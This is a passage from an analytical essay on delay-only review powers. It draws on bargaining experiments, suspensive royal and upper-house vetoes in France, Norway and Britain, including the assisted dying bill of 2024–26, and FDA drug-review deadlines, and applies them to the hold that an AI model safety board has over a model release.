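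Their most useful result for review bodies comes from varying the range of costs. Costs ran from 95 to 405 points a second in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A player whose cost was below 100 made a profit even while sharing the market, so had no reason to leave. About 2 percent of players were in this position with the narrow range and about 14 percent with the wide one. The theory predicts that people will give up sooner when they are more likely to be facing an opponent who can wait forever, and contests were indeed shorter in the wide sessions. This supports the idea that secure salaries strengthen a safety board, because management may give in earlier if it thinks the members might lose nothing by waiting.

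Oprea and colleagues also tested whether people leave earlier when staying means losing money than when it means missing out on money they could earn elsewhere. They found no significant difference.

The theory seems to do worse when everyone knows everyone else's costs. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman ran a game in 2004 in which one of three players had to volunteer to bear a cost for the group. In equilibrium, one particular player should volunteer immediately. Oprea and colleagues report that this player was the volunteer only 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if one of the three were picked at random. This is a reason to doubt the formal argument that a board with an expiring hold will reason backwards from the last day and give up on the first. People may not reason this way, or may not trust others to do so.

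### Whether deadlines speed up agreement

In bargaining experiments, people tend to agree just before time runs out. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented this "deadline effect" in 1988. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that changes in the set-up affect this clustering of agreements near the deadline much less than they affect the terms of the deals. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In one sample of civil lawsuits cited there, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and another 13 percent on the day of the trial.

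Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test whether people delay agreement on purpose or simply need the time. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth $1.25 in all. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either offer at least one more token or end the game, in which case both get nothing. The responder can refuse as often as they like. Of these experiments, this game is about the closest to a reviewer that keeps renewing its hold until the company makes a better offer.

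If both players care only about money and there is no deadline, the responder should get 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by adding a token than by walking away. With a deadline, the proposer can instead wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to ask for more.

Ninety-six people, mostly Boston students, played 25 rounds of bargaining each, either without a deadline or with a limit of one or three minutes. On average, they reached agreement later with the three-minute limit than with no deadline. Without a deadline, 42 percent of agreements came within the first 40 seconds, compared with 15 percent under the three-minute limit. About three-quarters of the agreements under that limit came in the last 20 seconds. Responders generally accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so the proposers were causing the delay.

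The deadline also shifted the split towards the proposer, but much less than the theory predicts. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the number of agreements Gneezy and colleagues report.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's predicted share (tokens) | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Responder's average share when they agreed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without agreement | 13% | 20% | 22% |
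| Responder's average over all games | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Proposer's average over all games | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |

The three-minute limit reduced responders' earnings by about 2.5 tokens a game but raised proposers' earnings by only about 0.6. The rest was lost in games where nobody got anything. Waiting until the last moment is only slightly profitable because it sometimes ruins the deal.

### How much a blocking player gains

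The responder in this game has a very strong position in theory but still got only slightly more than half, because proposers sometimes ended the game, apparently out of a sense of fairness. When responders without a deadline refused 13 tokens, the proposer ended the game in 25 of 128 cases and took nothing rather than offer 14. A responder who refused 13 in the hope of 14 could therefore expect only about 11.3 tokens, and did better by accepting.

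In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder can refuse only once, and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept almost any offer, so the proposer should keep nearly everything. In practice, responders get much closer to half, so being able to refuse once is worth much more than the theory predicts. In the game with unlimited refusals, being able to refuse is worth much less than predicted. The blocking player gains at the other's expense in both games, but the players' ideas of a fair split limit how much.

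This may not hold for companies and review bodies. Two strangers dividing $1.25 have an obvious fair split, and either can afford to give up the money to punish greed. A company with $300 million at stake may be much less willing to give it up, and there is no obvious halfway point between shipping a model and repairing it.

In a further version, the proposer could react to a refusal by dropping the first responder for good and starting again with a second. Among the 63 people who played this version, the average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline, compared with 13.3 with a single responder. With a three-minute limit it was 8.5, and over the last five rounds it fell to 7.1, which suggests that proposers learned to use their advantage. Refusing is much less effective if the other side can take its proposal to someone else, so a company that could choose between two safety boards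 would probably get easier terms from both.

### Very short deadlines

Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, found that a shorter deadline mostly made people fail to agree rather than compromise. They had 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey bargain in pairs over a salary budget of 15,000 or 27,000 points, worth 60 or 108 lira. The students first took a quiz and learned which of the two had done better. They also learned that the better performer had received two-thirds of the budget in the past, so each pair had two plausible fair splits to argue about. They could chat and make offers freely, but if they ran out of time, both got nothing.

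Of the pairs given ten minutes to negotiate, 4.5 percent failed to agree, compared with 31.4 percent of those given 90 seconds and 38.1 percent of those given 45 seconds. The students had time to exchange several offers even under the shortest limit, so typing speed doesn't explain the failures. Their first proposals and concessions were similar under every limit. Time pressure raised the failure rate most among pairs whose first proposals were far apart.

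This doesn't fit well with older work. Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite a survey of earlier studies, most of which found that people concede more under time pressure. The conflict between two ideas of fairness may explain the difference. Safety disputes often involve such a conflict, since management can appeal to its past releases and the board to the new model's risks. If that explanation is right, a very short review period could lead to more failures to agree, and where the release goes ahead by default when the period ends, the model would ship unchanged after each failure.

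Time pressure can make a reviewer more likely to say no. In one ultimatum experiment, responders under time pressure rejected about 60 percent of offers, compared with 20 percent when they had plenty of time. The difference disappeared once people had played several times, so time pressure may matter more for a new board than for one that reviews proposals every month.

### The untested case

None of these experiments tests a delay-only power. In the waiting contests, whoever stays longer wins outright. In the bargaining games, running out of time leaves both sides with nothing, so either player can block a deal for good. By contrast, when a delay-only hold expires and the default is to proceed, the proposer gets what it wanted and loses only time.

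The experiments also leave out much of what can make a delay useful. Participants learn nothing about the prize while they wait, and they have no directors to persuade and no public watching to see who stands firm. Because sessions last only about an hour, the experiments can't capture what happens when people change jobs, lose elections or abolish the other side's powers.

A small change to the game that Gneezy and colleagues used would at least test the effect of the default. The proposer would start with 25 tokens, lose one for every ten seconds without agreement, and keep the remaining seven if three minutes passed without a deal. The responder would get only what the proposer agreed to hand over. Players who cared only about money could agree on a payment of up to 18 tokens at the start, but no more than 3 with 30 seconds left. Responders would probably get less than 18 even if they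 asked at once, because proposers in the original game often turned down lopsided deals. Comparing the results with those from a version in which both players get nothing at expiry would show how much of the responder's share depends on the default.

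## Kings and upper houses that could only delay laws

France, Norway and Britain have all let a king or an upper house delay a law, but the law took effect anyway if the elected house kept passing it. The laboratory games leave out this arrangement. The countries differed on how many votes it required and whether an election had to come in between.

| | Times the elected house had to pass the law | Elections required in between | Shortest wait |
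|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1791 | Three | Two | About two years |
| Norway, 1814 | Three | Two | About six years |
| Britain, 1911 | Three | None | Two years |
| Britain, 1949 | Two | None | One year |

### France: too long to wait

France's National Assembly chose a suspensive veto in September 1789 as a compromise between members who wanted the king to have an absolute veto and those who wanted him to have none. Under the constitution of 1791, Louis XVI had two months to accept or refuse a decree. A decree he refused became law only if the next two legislatures passed it in the same terms. A legislature normally sat for two years, so a decree he refused in November 1791 could not take effect before the spring of 1795. Tax decrees did not need his assent.

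Louis XVI first refused a decree of 9 November 1791 that gave the émigrés gathering across the frontier, many of them nobles, until 1 January to disperse or face the death penalty as conspirators. In December he refused a decree against the refractory priests, who had rejected the revolutionary settlement of the church. It required them to swear a civic oath within eight days or lose their pensions and come under official suspicion. After France went to war with Austria in April 1792, he refused two more decrees. One allowed the authorities to deport a refractory priest if twenty citizens of his canton denounced him, and the other set up a camp of 20,000 provincial guardsmen near Paris.

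The decrees' supporters believed they faced an invasion and a conspiracy at home, so decrees that took effect in 1795 would be useless to them. On 20 June 1792 a crowd broke into the Tuileries palace and demanded that the king withdraw his vetoes. He put on a red cap of liberty and drank the nation's health, but he kept the vetoes. Provincial guardsmen came to Paris anyway, and some of them helped to storm the palace on 10 August. The Assembly suspended the king that day and gave the blocked decrees the force of law.

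Liberty, Equality, Fraternity partly blames the vetoes for the monarchy's fall, but Louis had also tried to flee the country in June 1791, and the commander of the invading Prussian army had just threatened Paris with destruction. People who already suspected the king of treason probably saw each veto as confirmation. The French case is therefore poor evidence against suspensive vetoes in general, but better evidence that a long delay is dangerous for the reviewer when the other side thinks the matter is urgent, because a lawful override that takes years gives that side little reason to stay within the law.

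### Norway: the veto and the ministers who signed it

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and began sharing a king with Sweden later that year. The constitution let a bill become law without the king's assent if three successive parliaments, each newly elected, passed it unchanged. The parliament, the Storting, at first met only every third year.

The Storting soon used the rule to abolish the nobility. It passed the bill in 1815 and again in 1818, and each time the reigning king refused assent. When it passed the bill a third time in 1821, King Karl Johan assented, since the bill would have become law without him. He then tried to have the constitution changed to give him an absolute veto, but the Storting rejected the change.

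The next big dispute was over whether the king's ministers could take part in the Storting's debates. This mattered because ministers who had to defend themselves in the chamber would come to depend on its majority instead of on the king. The Storting voted to admit them in 1872, and the king refused. It voted to admit them again in 1874, 1877 and 1880, after three different elections, and King Oscar II refused each time.

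The third of those votes would have overridden the king's veto of an ordinary bill, but this was a constitutional amendment, and the constitution's article on amendments did not mention the king. Oscar claimed that his veto over amendments was therefore absolute, and the law faculty of the university in Christiania (now Oslo) agreed. Many in the opposition concluded from the same omission that he had no veto over amendments at all. A middle view was that the three-parliament rule applied to amendments too. In June 1880 the Storting declared the amendment valid without the king's assent, and the government refused to publish it as law.

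The opposition couldn't remove the king, so it set out to remove the ministers who had advised him. It won a large majority in the election of 1882 and impeached the whole cabinet. The court of impeachment combined the judges of the Supreme Court with members of one division of the Storting, which the opposition had filled with its own supporters. In February 1884 the court convicted the prime minister, Christian August Selmer, and stripped him of office. That June King Oscar appointed the opposition's leader, Johan Sverdrup, prime minister, and ministers soon began sitting in the Storting. The two sides never settled whether the king's veto over amendments was absolute.

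After 1884 the king's veto mattered much less, because he needed a minister's signature to act and his ministers now answered to the Storting. In 1905 the Storting passed a law giving Norway its own consular service, separate from Sweden's. Oscar refused his assent on 27 May. This was an ordinary law, so under the constitution he could only have delayed it until two more elections had passed. The cabinet refused to countersign his decision and resigned, and Oscar admitted that he could not form another. On 7 June the Storting declared that he had ceased to function as king of Norway and that the union with Sweden was over. In a referendum that August, 368,208 Norwegians voted for the dissolution and 184 against.

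The Storting could have waited for its consular law, as it had waited to abolish the nobility. But by 1905 its leaders wanted to leave the union anyway, and the veto gave them an opportunity. A reviewer whose power to delay depends on someone else's signature can therefore lose that power even if the rules granting it stay the same.

### Britain: from veto to delay

Until 1911 the House of Lords could block any bill permanently. Its members were nearly all hereditary peers, most of them Conservatives. The only remedy was for the monarch, on the prime minister's advice, to create enough new peers to outvote them. In 2005 the House of Lords, which was then also the country's highest court, set out this history in its judgment in *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)*. In 1893 the peers rejected Home Rule (self-government) for Ireland by 419 votes to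 41. Between 1906 and 1909 they rejected or wrecked ten bills from a Liberal government that had won a landslide.

One of the ten was the budget of 1909. The elected House of Commons passed it by 379 votes to 149, and the Lords rejected it by 350 to 75. The Lords had not rejected a budget for at least 150 years, because by long custom the Commons controlled taxation. The Liberals called an election over the Lords' veto and, in January 1910, won only two more seats than the Conservatives, but 40 Labour and 82 Irish nationalist members supported them. The peers then passed the budget without a vote.

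The concession came too late to save the veto. The Irish members wanted Home Rule, which the Lords could block as long as they kept the veto. Party leaders met in private to seek a compromise and tentatively agreed that a joint sitting of the two houses should settle some disputes. The talks failed because the Conservatives wanted constitutional bills, including Home Rule, to go to a referendum instead. After a second election in December and a threat to create hundreds of peers, the Lords approved the limit on their power in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114.

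#### The steps of the override

UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* (1911) sets a separate, very short clock for money bills, which deal only with matters such as taxation and public spending. If the Lords have not passed one unamended within a month, it becomes law without them. For most other bills the override works as follows:

1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the end of the session, the parliamentary working period that usually lasts about a year.
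2. The Lords reject it. Failing to pass the bill counts as rejecting it, and so does insisting on amendments that the Commons won't accept.
3. The Commons passes the same bill in the next session, and the Lords reject it again. In the original text this had to happen in a third session too.
4. A minimum time must separate the Commons' first debate on the principle of the bill, its "second reading" in the first session, from its final passage there in the last. This was two years in 1911 and has been one year since 1949.
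5. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that these conditions have been met, and the bill goes to the monarch for assent unless the Commons decides otherwise.

The second step matters most, because it stops the Lords from blocking a bill by doing nothing. The month's notice protects the Lords, since the Commons can't send up a bill on the last day and treat their silence as a rejection. No court may question the Speaker's certificate.

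The Lords kept their absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which prevents a Commons majority from using the override to put off an election. The override also doesn't cover private bills, which apply only to particular people or organisations, or bills that start in the Lords.

The requirement that the Commons send up "the same bill" is strict. The Commons can change the bill only to update dates or include changes the Lords made the first time. It can also send a list of "suggested amendments" alongside the unchanged bill, but these go into the law only if the Lords agree to them. The rule prevents a government from using two sessions of delay to push through something the peers have never seen, but it also makes it hard for the Commons to correct a mistake it discovers during the wait.

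Irish Home Rule was one of the first bills to go through the whole procedure. The Commons first passed it in January 1913, and it became law only in September 1914, some weeks after the First World War began. Parliament immediately suspended it for the rest of the war, and it never took effect. Ulster unionists were arming against it, so it might have failed in any case. Still, without the Lords' delay, Home Rule would have been law for more than a year before the war.

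#### The cut of 1949

The Labour government elected in 1945 shortened the delay because it expected the Lords to reject its planned bill to nationalise iron and steel. With a two-year delay, a bill from the later part of a parliament might not become law before the next election. The House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005) quotes a legal textbook's account that the peers had let Labour's nationalisation bills of 1945–47 through, with useful technical amendments, and never insisted on a change that the Commons refused. But according to the textbook, Labour's manifesto had not clearly promised to nationalise iron and steel.

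The government therefore used the 1911 procedure to pass a bill shortening that procedure. The Commons held the second reading on 11 November 1947, and the Lords rejected the bill the following June. To avoid waiting for another ordinary session, the government held a special one from 14 September to 25 October 1948, in which the Commons passed the bill in two days and the Lords rejected it two days later. The Commons passed it for the third time on 14 November 1949, three days after the required two years from the second reading had ended. It became law on 16 December. Requiring the Commons to pass the bill in three sessions was a weak safeguard, because the government could create a session when it needed one, and only the two-year minimum really held it back.

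The government never needed the new rule for iron and steel. In a compromise with the Lords, it agreed not to appoint the corporation that would run the industry until after the next general election. This gave the peers the electoral test they wanted, although they still lost half of their delaying power.

Reviewers can lose their powers without overusing them. The Lords provoked the Act of 1911 with years of rejections, but in 1947 they were showing restraint, and the government still moved to reduce their powers because it expected one particular refusal.

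### The hunting ban and the challenge in court

The Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales, is the most recent law passed over the Lords' objections.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2002 | Second reading in the Commons, which starts the one-year minimum |
| 9 July 2003 | The Commons passes the bill |
| November 2003 | The session ends before the Lords have finished with it |
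| 15 September 2004 | The Commons passes an identical bill in a day |
| 16 September 2004 | The Lords receive it |
| 16 November 2004 | The Commons rejects the Lords' plan for licensed hunting by 344 votes to 173 |
| 18 November 2004 | The Lords reject a final compromise, and the bill becomes law |
| 13 October 2005 | The Lords, sitting as a court, reject a claim that the Act is invalid |

The minister in charge, Alun Michael, told MPs that the Lords had let the first session run out without finishing the bill, "although it had the time to do so", according to Hansard's *Hunting Bill*, the official record of the debate. Under the Parliament Act, failing to finish the bill had the same effect as voting it down.

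As a concession, the government also sent the bill to the Lords with a suggested amendment that would have postponed the start of the hunting ban (Hansard, 2004). The peers wanted licensed hunting instead, which MPs voted down (Horse & Hound, *MPs reject hunting compromise*, 2004). On the last day ministers proposed starting the ban in 2006, after the next general election. The peers refused this too (Russell and Brown, *Day of chaos ends with fox-hunting ban forced into law*, 2004), so the ban began in February 2005.

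This seems an odd choice for people who wanted hunting to continue, since the hunts lost at least ten months as a result. The peers may have wanted Labour to go into the election with the ban in force and its opponents angry, or they may have been unwilling to agree to a ban on any date. Either way, they refused the best terms on offer even though they faced an override.

Hunting supporters then argued in court that the ban was invalid because the Act of 1949 was itself invalid. They said the Lords had delegated a limited power to the Commons and the monarch in 1911, and that a delegate can't enlarge its own powers. Several eminent constitutional lawyers had made this argument since the 1950s. The Court of Appeal partly accepted it, holding that the 1911 procedure could be used for a modest change such as the one in 1949 but not for a fundamental one.

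All nine judges in the House of Lords rejected the challenge. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, held that the Act of 1911 had restricted the Lords and created a second way to make full Acts of Parliament, and had not delegated any power. It applied to "any" public bill apart from a few stated exceptions, and in 1910 and 1911 the Commons had voted down attempts to exempt constitutional bills. He also rejected the Court of Appeal's distinction, because everyone in 1911 knew that the Act would first be used for Irish Home Rule, which was not a modest change.

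By this reasoning, a majority that can override a delay can also use the override to shorten the delay. Lord Bingham thought it could even extend the life of a parliament without the Lords' consent, by first passing a bill to remove their veto over such extensions and then passing a second bill to make the extension. Several of his colleagues disagreed. The rules that protect a power to delay need to be explicitly exempt from the override if they are to last.

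### Why there are only seven

UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* lists seven laws passed under the override for bills other than money bills:

| Law | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Granted Irish Home Rule, which never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Disestablished the Anglican Church in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay from two years to one |
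| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed British courts to try people for war crimes committed under Nazi rule |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Brought in voting by party list for European elections |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Made the age of consent the same for gay and straight people |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs |

The Lords agreed to three further bills after they came back for a second session. One, the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Bill of 1976–77, became law only after the government dropped ship-repair companies from it.

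A public lawyer writing in LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026) explains that the Act "is rarely used because it rarely has to be used". The peers know that they will lose if the Commons insists. They also follow the Salisbury Convention, an understanding that they don't vote down bills promised in the government's election manifesto. Governments, meanwhile, dislike waiting. Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a guide from a parliamentary research body, puts the minimum delay at 13 months over two sessions. A minister with a crowded programme may well prefer to accept an amendment, much as Tsebelis and Money's bargaining model would predict.

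The seven laws are therefore a very unrepresentative sample, because they come from the few disputes in which neither side gave way. The list leaves out every bill that a government softened to avoid a delay, which is a success for the delaying power, and every objection that the peers dropped because they expected an override, which is a failure. In both cases, the bill is recorded as having passed in the ordinary way. The Hansard Society says nobody can accurately estimate how often the Lords have backed down, and it would be just as hard to count the bills that ministers never introduced.

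Counting overrides can't show whether a delaying chamber is weak or strong. The iron and steel compromise shows what happened in one case, and ministers' papers and interviews could show what happened in others. But a government has reasons to present a forced retreat as a change of mind, and the Lords have reasons to claim credit for changes ministers would have made anyway.

### Assisted dying: running out of time

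The bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales shows how a power to delay can defeat a measure without a vote to reject it. The bill would have let adults with less than six months to live get help to die if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, introduced it in October 2024 as a private member's bill, after coming first in the lottery that gives MPs outside the government time for their own proposals. The government was neutral, and MPs voted according to conscience.

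The Commons backed the assisted dying bill by 330 votes to 275 in November 2024 and by 314 to 291 in June 2025. It then went to the Lords, where members tabled more than 1,200 amendments. LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying* reports that seven peers tabled or sponsored more than 800 of them. Managers added sitting days, but after 14 days in committee the bill was nowhere near finished.

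A government bill would have been much harder to stop this way. It can carry over from one session to the next, while a private member's bill dies when the session ends, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* Private members' bills are also normally debated only on Fridays, according to WTOP's *Bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). The bill's opponents could therefore stop it without a majority in the Lords by prolonging debate until the spring, and the last scheduled debate ended without a vote on 24 April 2026. In theory peers can only delay a bill from the Commons, but delaying this one until the session ended had the effect of a veto because its backbench sponsor had no control over the timetable.

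In January Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, had already suggested that the bill could become law in spring 2027 under the Parliament Act, which would override the Lords, according to The Independent's *Assisted dying supporters reject bullying claims as use of Parliament Act raised*. A source close to Labour opponents called the threat "the act of a bully", and a former Commons clerk replied that it was ordinary legal process.

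Using the Act to pass the bill was possible but difficult. In *The assisted dying bill*, England and Fox (2026) pointed out that nobody had ever used the Act for a private member's bill. Supporters would have needed another good draw in the lottery, debating time that only the government could readily provide, and a text identical to the one the Commons had passed in 2025. England and Fox wrote that a neutral government would arguably still have a duty to find the time, because its inaction would otherwise frustrate the elected house.

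Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the lottery and brought the bill back. On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports. The override requires the Commons to pass a bill in two successive sessions, so the 2025 vote no longer counts, and a future bill would have to start again.

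The totals suggest that the bill lost supporters more than it gained opponents. Between June 2025 and September 2026, votes in favour fell by 44 and votes against fell by five. The totals don't show how many MPs switched sides and how many stayed away. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abstained, while his predecessor, Keir Starmer, had voted for the bill both times. It is therefore unclear how much the Lords' objections changed MPs' minds and how much the delay simply allowed time for the political situation to change.

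#### Obstruction or a second look

Supporters of the bill objected that a handful of unelected people had overruled the elected house without putting the question to a vote. After the bill fell, Falconer blamed "pure obstructionism by a small number" (Euronews, 2026). More than 100 peers had made a similar complaint in a letter before the September vote, saying that their house had failed to do its job of scrutinising the bill and sending it back to the Commons for a decision.

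Their opponents said they had scrutinised the bill. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and the Royal College of Physicians, both neutral on the principle of assisted dying, had come to regard this bill as unsafe. Critics worried about the coercion of vulnerable people and about doctors' ability to predict how long a patient will live. In Nation.Cymru's *Assisted dying Bill to fall but issue not going away, say campaigners* (2026), the head of the campaign group Care Not Killing praises the Lords for exposing the bill's "fatal flaws".

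The concentration of amendments among seven peers is better evidence of obstruction than the number proposed or agreed, though a small group can also have valid objections. According to England and Fox, the Lords agreed to only three of the 1,200 amendments. That looks more like stalling than repair, but peers often use the committee stage to explore problems and save their votes for the next stage, which this bill never reached.

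The two sides were in part repeating an argument from 1948, when party leaders tried to agree on how long the Lords could delay a bill. Labour offered nine months from the bill's final passage in the Commons or a year from its second reading, whichever was longer. The Conservatives wanted twelve months from final passage. According to the House of Lords Library, the talks failed, with the parties only three months apart, because of a deeper disagreement about what the delay was for. Labour thought it should give each house time to consider the other's amendments, while the Conservatives thought that on a serious and doubtful question it should give the public time to learn about the issue and form a view.

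The Lords failed by Labour's standard in 2026 because they returned no amendments to the assisted dying bill for the Commons to consider, but they did rather better by the Conservatives', since the country had another year to debate the bill and the Commons then reached a different decision. However, MPs were voting again on an unchanged text, so those who wanted assisted dying with stronger safeguards had no easy way to ask for it. The rule that a resubmitted bill must be identical protects the Lords from surprises, but here it also made the Commons' reconsideration less useful.

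A deadline for the Lords would better separate scrutinising a bill from blocking it by delay. In 2004 a group of Labour peers proposed a time limit for bills in their house and a way to resolve disagreements between the two chambers. If the Lords had to vote on a private member's bill within, say, six months, opponents could still expose its weaknesses and propose changes, but they couldn't kill it by prolonging debate. The peers would have to reject the bill openly or send it back, and the Commons would know what the Lords wanted it to reconsider.

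## Drug and patent reviews: what deadlines and repeat filings do to decisions

A deadline makes a reviewer decide, but it may also make the decision worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992, so researchers can compare the drugs it approved just before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The US patent office has comparable records on repeat filing. The FDA has much more than a power to delay, because it can keep a drug off the market indefinitely. The patent office's refusals are closer to delays, because an applicant who pays another fee can nearly always try again.

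### How the drug clock works

Until 1992 the FDA had no effective time limit for reviewing a company's application to sell a new drug. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted goals for how quickly it would finish reviews. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), the deadline is six months after submission for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The FDA is supposed to finish nine reviews in ten on time.

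If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency acts. No law requires the FDA to be on time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Congress considers the agency's punctuality when it renews the FDA's review fees every few years. In 2008 those fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, so many reviewers could have lost their jobs if the agency had been persistently late. Once a drug is late, though, the FDA has less reason to hurry, because that drug can no longer count towards the year's goal. The pressure to decide is therefore greatest in the last weeks before the deadline.

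The FDA can also meet a goal by turning the drug down. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drugs, made this point to CTV News in 2008, saying the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. A refusal sends the work back to the company, and Carpenter and colleagues think it carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation than an approval that goes wrong. The agency sometimes lets the date pass. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* describes how missed dates had become fairly common again by about 2022, after more than a decade of very punctual reviews.

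### Approvals at the last minute

Review deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month. Under a six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. For other drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline was shortened to 10 months. There were no such peaks before 1992. Little besides the deadline could plausibly explain a shift of exactly two months.

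The fall in approvals after the deadline is less clear. Priority drugs still had a high chance of approval in months seven and nine, and under the 10-month clock the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. The FDA evidently hurried to meet its goals but kept working on the drugs that missed them.

Researchers disagree much more about whether hurrying made the approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The agency approved 97 of them in the last two months before their deadlines. About 14 percent of those 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. The 2012 paper extended the data to 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the company's experience and the year.

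| | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 313 | 337 |
| Odds ratio for withdrawal on safety grounds | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| Odds ratio for a new "black-box" warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |

A black-box warning is the most serious warning on an American drug label. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, and those for the 2012 study are calculated from its standard errors. An odds ratio of 6.9 means that if 2 percent of the other drugs had to leave the market, about 12 percent of the last-minute drugs would. In the 2012 study, last-minute drugs also drew about 70 percent more safety alerts.

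The intervals are so wide because serious problems are rare. The percentages from 2008 amount to about 14 affected drugs in the last-minute group and six or seven in the other. If three or four of these drugs had been put in the wrong group, the result could look very different.

FDA staff said that something like this had happened. The economist Clark Nardinelli and colleagues at the agency challenged the 2008 study, and the Harvard team rechecked its statistics and stood by them. After the 2012 paper, Nardinelli responded again, this time with Schick and Lanthier. *Time Enough for Safety* reports that the 2012 paper's data contained several clear errors and that the paper left out obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data and adding those factors, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA staff have an interest in defending FDA approvals, but that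 doesn't make them wrong about the data. Still, a non-significant result from so few withdrawals is weak evidence that rushing is harmless.

#### Hard cases or rushed ones

Even with perfect data, the pattern has another possible explanation. Reviewers might approve the clear cases in month seven and spend the remaining time before the deadline on drugs with worrying data. The drugs they approve in month ten would then have more safety problems even if nobody had rushed, and they would have received more scrutiny than the early ones.

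Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching last-minute drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when reviewers weren't rushing to meet a deadline. They report that the association held in both comparisons. The second is more convincing, because hard cases presumably took longer before 1992 too. But matching can only account for what the researchers recorded, and the data don't include reviewers' private doubts about a drug.

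There is some evidence of how rushing might do harm. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications. The inspectors also found that deadlines encouraged a rush to finalise drug labels at the end of the review. If hasty labels are the main problem, the FDA could reduce it by starting on them earlier, without moving the deadline.

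A broader comparison, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (again including Nardinelli), gives no sign that the 1992 law made drugs less safe overall. It found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. Both findings could be right. The staff of the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, partly because of the fees, so better reviews of most drugs may have made up for worse reviews of the last-minute ones.

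### What waiting costs patients

Slow reviews also harm people, but nobody files a report when a patient dies for lack of a drug still under review. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, adds that strict standards may lead companies to develop fewer new drugs.

The best-known attempt to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from unsafe drugs favours speed. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the user-fee law was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety at 56,000 years at most. However, they calculated the benefit by converting an estimated economic gain into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer.

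Their estimate also covers the whole law, which introduced money and deadlines together. The extra reviewers may have produced most of the gain and the deadlines most of the harm, in which case Congress could have done better by paying for the reviewers without setting deadlines. But without deadlines, the FDA might have spent the money on slower, more thorough reviews. Nobody has tried the money and the deadlines separately, so the estimates can't settle this.

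Patient groups, including AIDS activists, pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster, and some of these campaigners came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues cite one activist who complained that the result was toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced "national priority vouchers" that would get a company a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. They were for products that served national priorities, such as meeting an unmet medical need or lowering drug prices.

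On paper, the voucher pilot changed little except the speed of the review. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the usual review teams write independent recommendations and discuss them with a council, and the relevant product centre makes the decision. When the FDA named the first nine recipients, it also reserved the right to extend a review for incomplete applications, manufacturing violations or other reasons, so a late decision still kept the product off the market.

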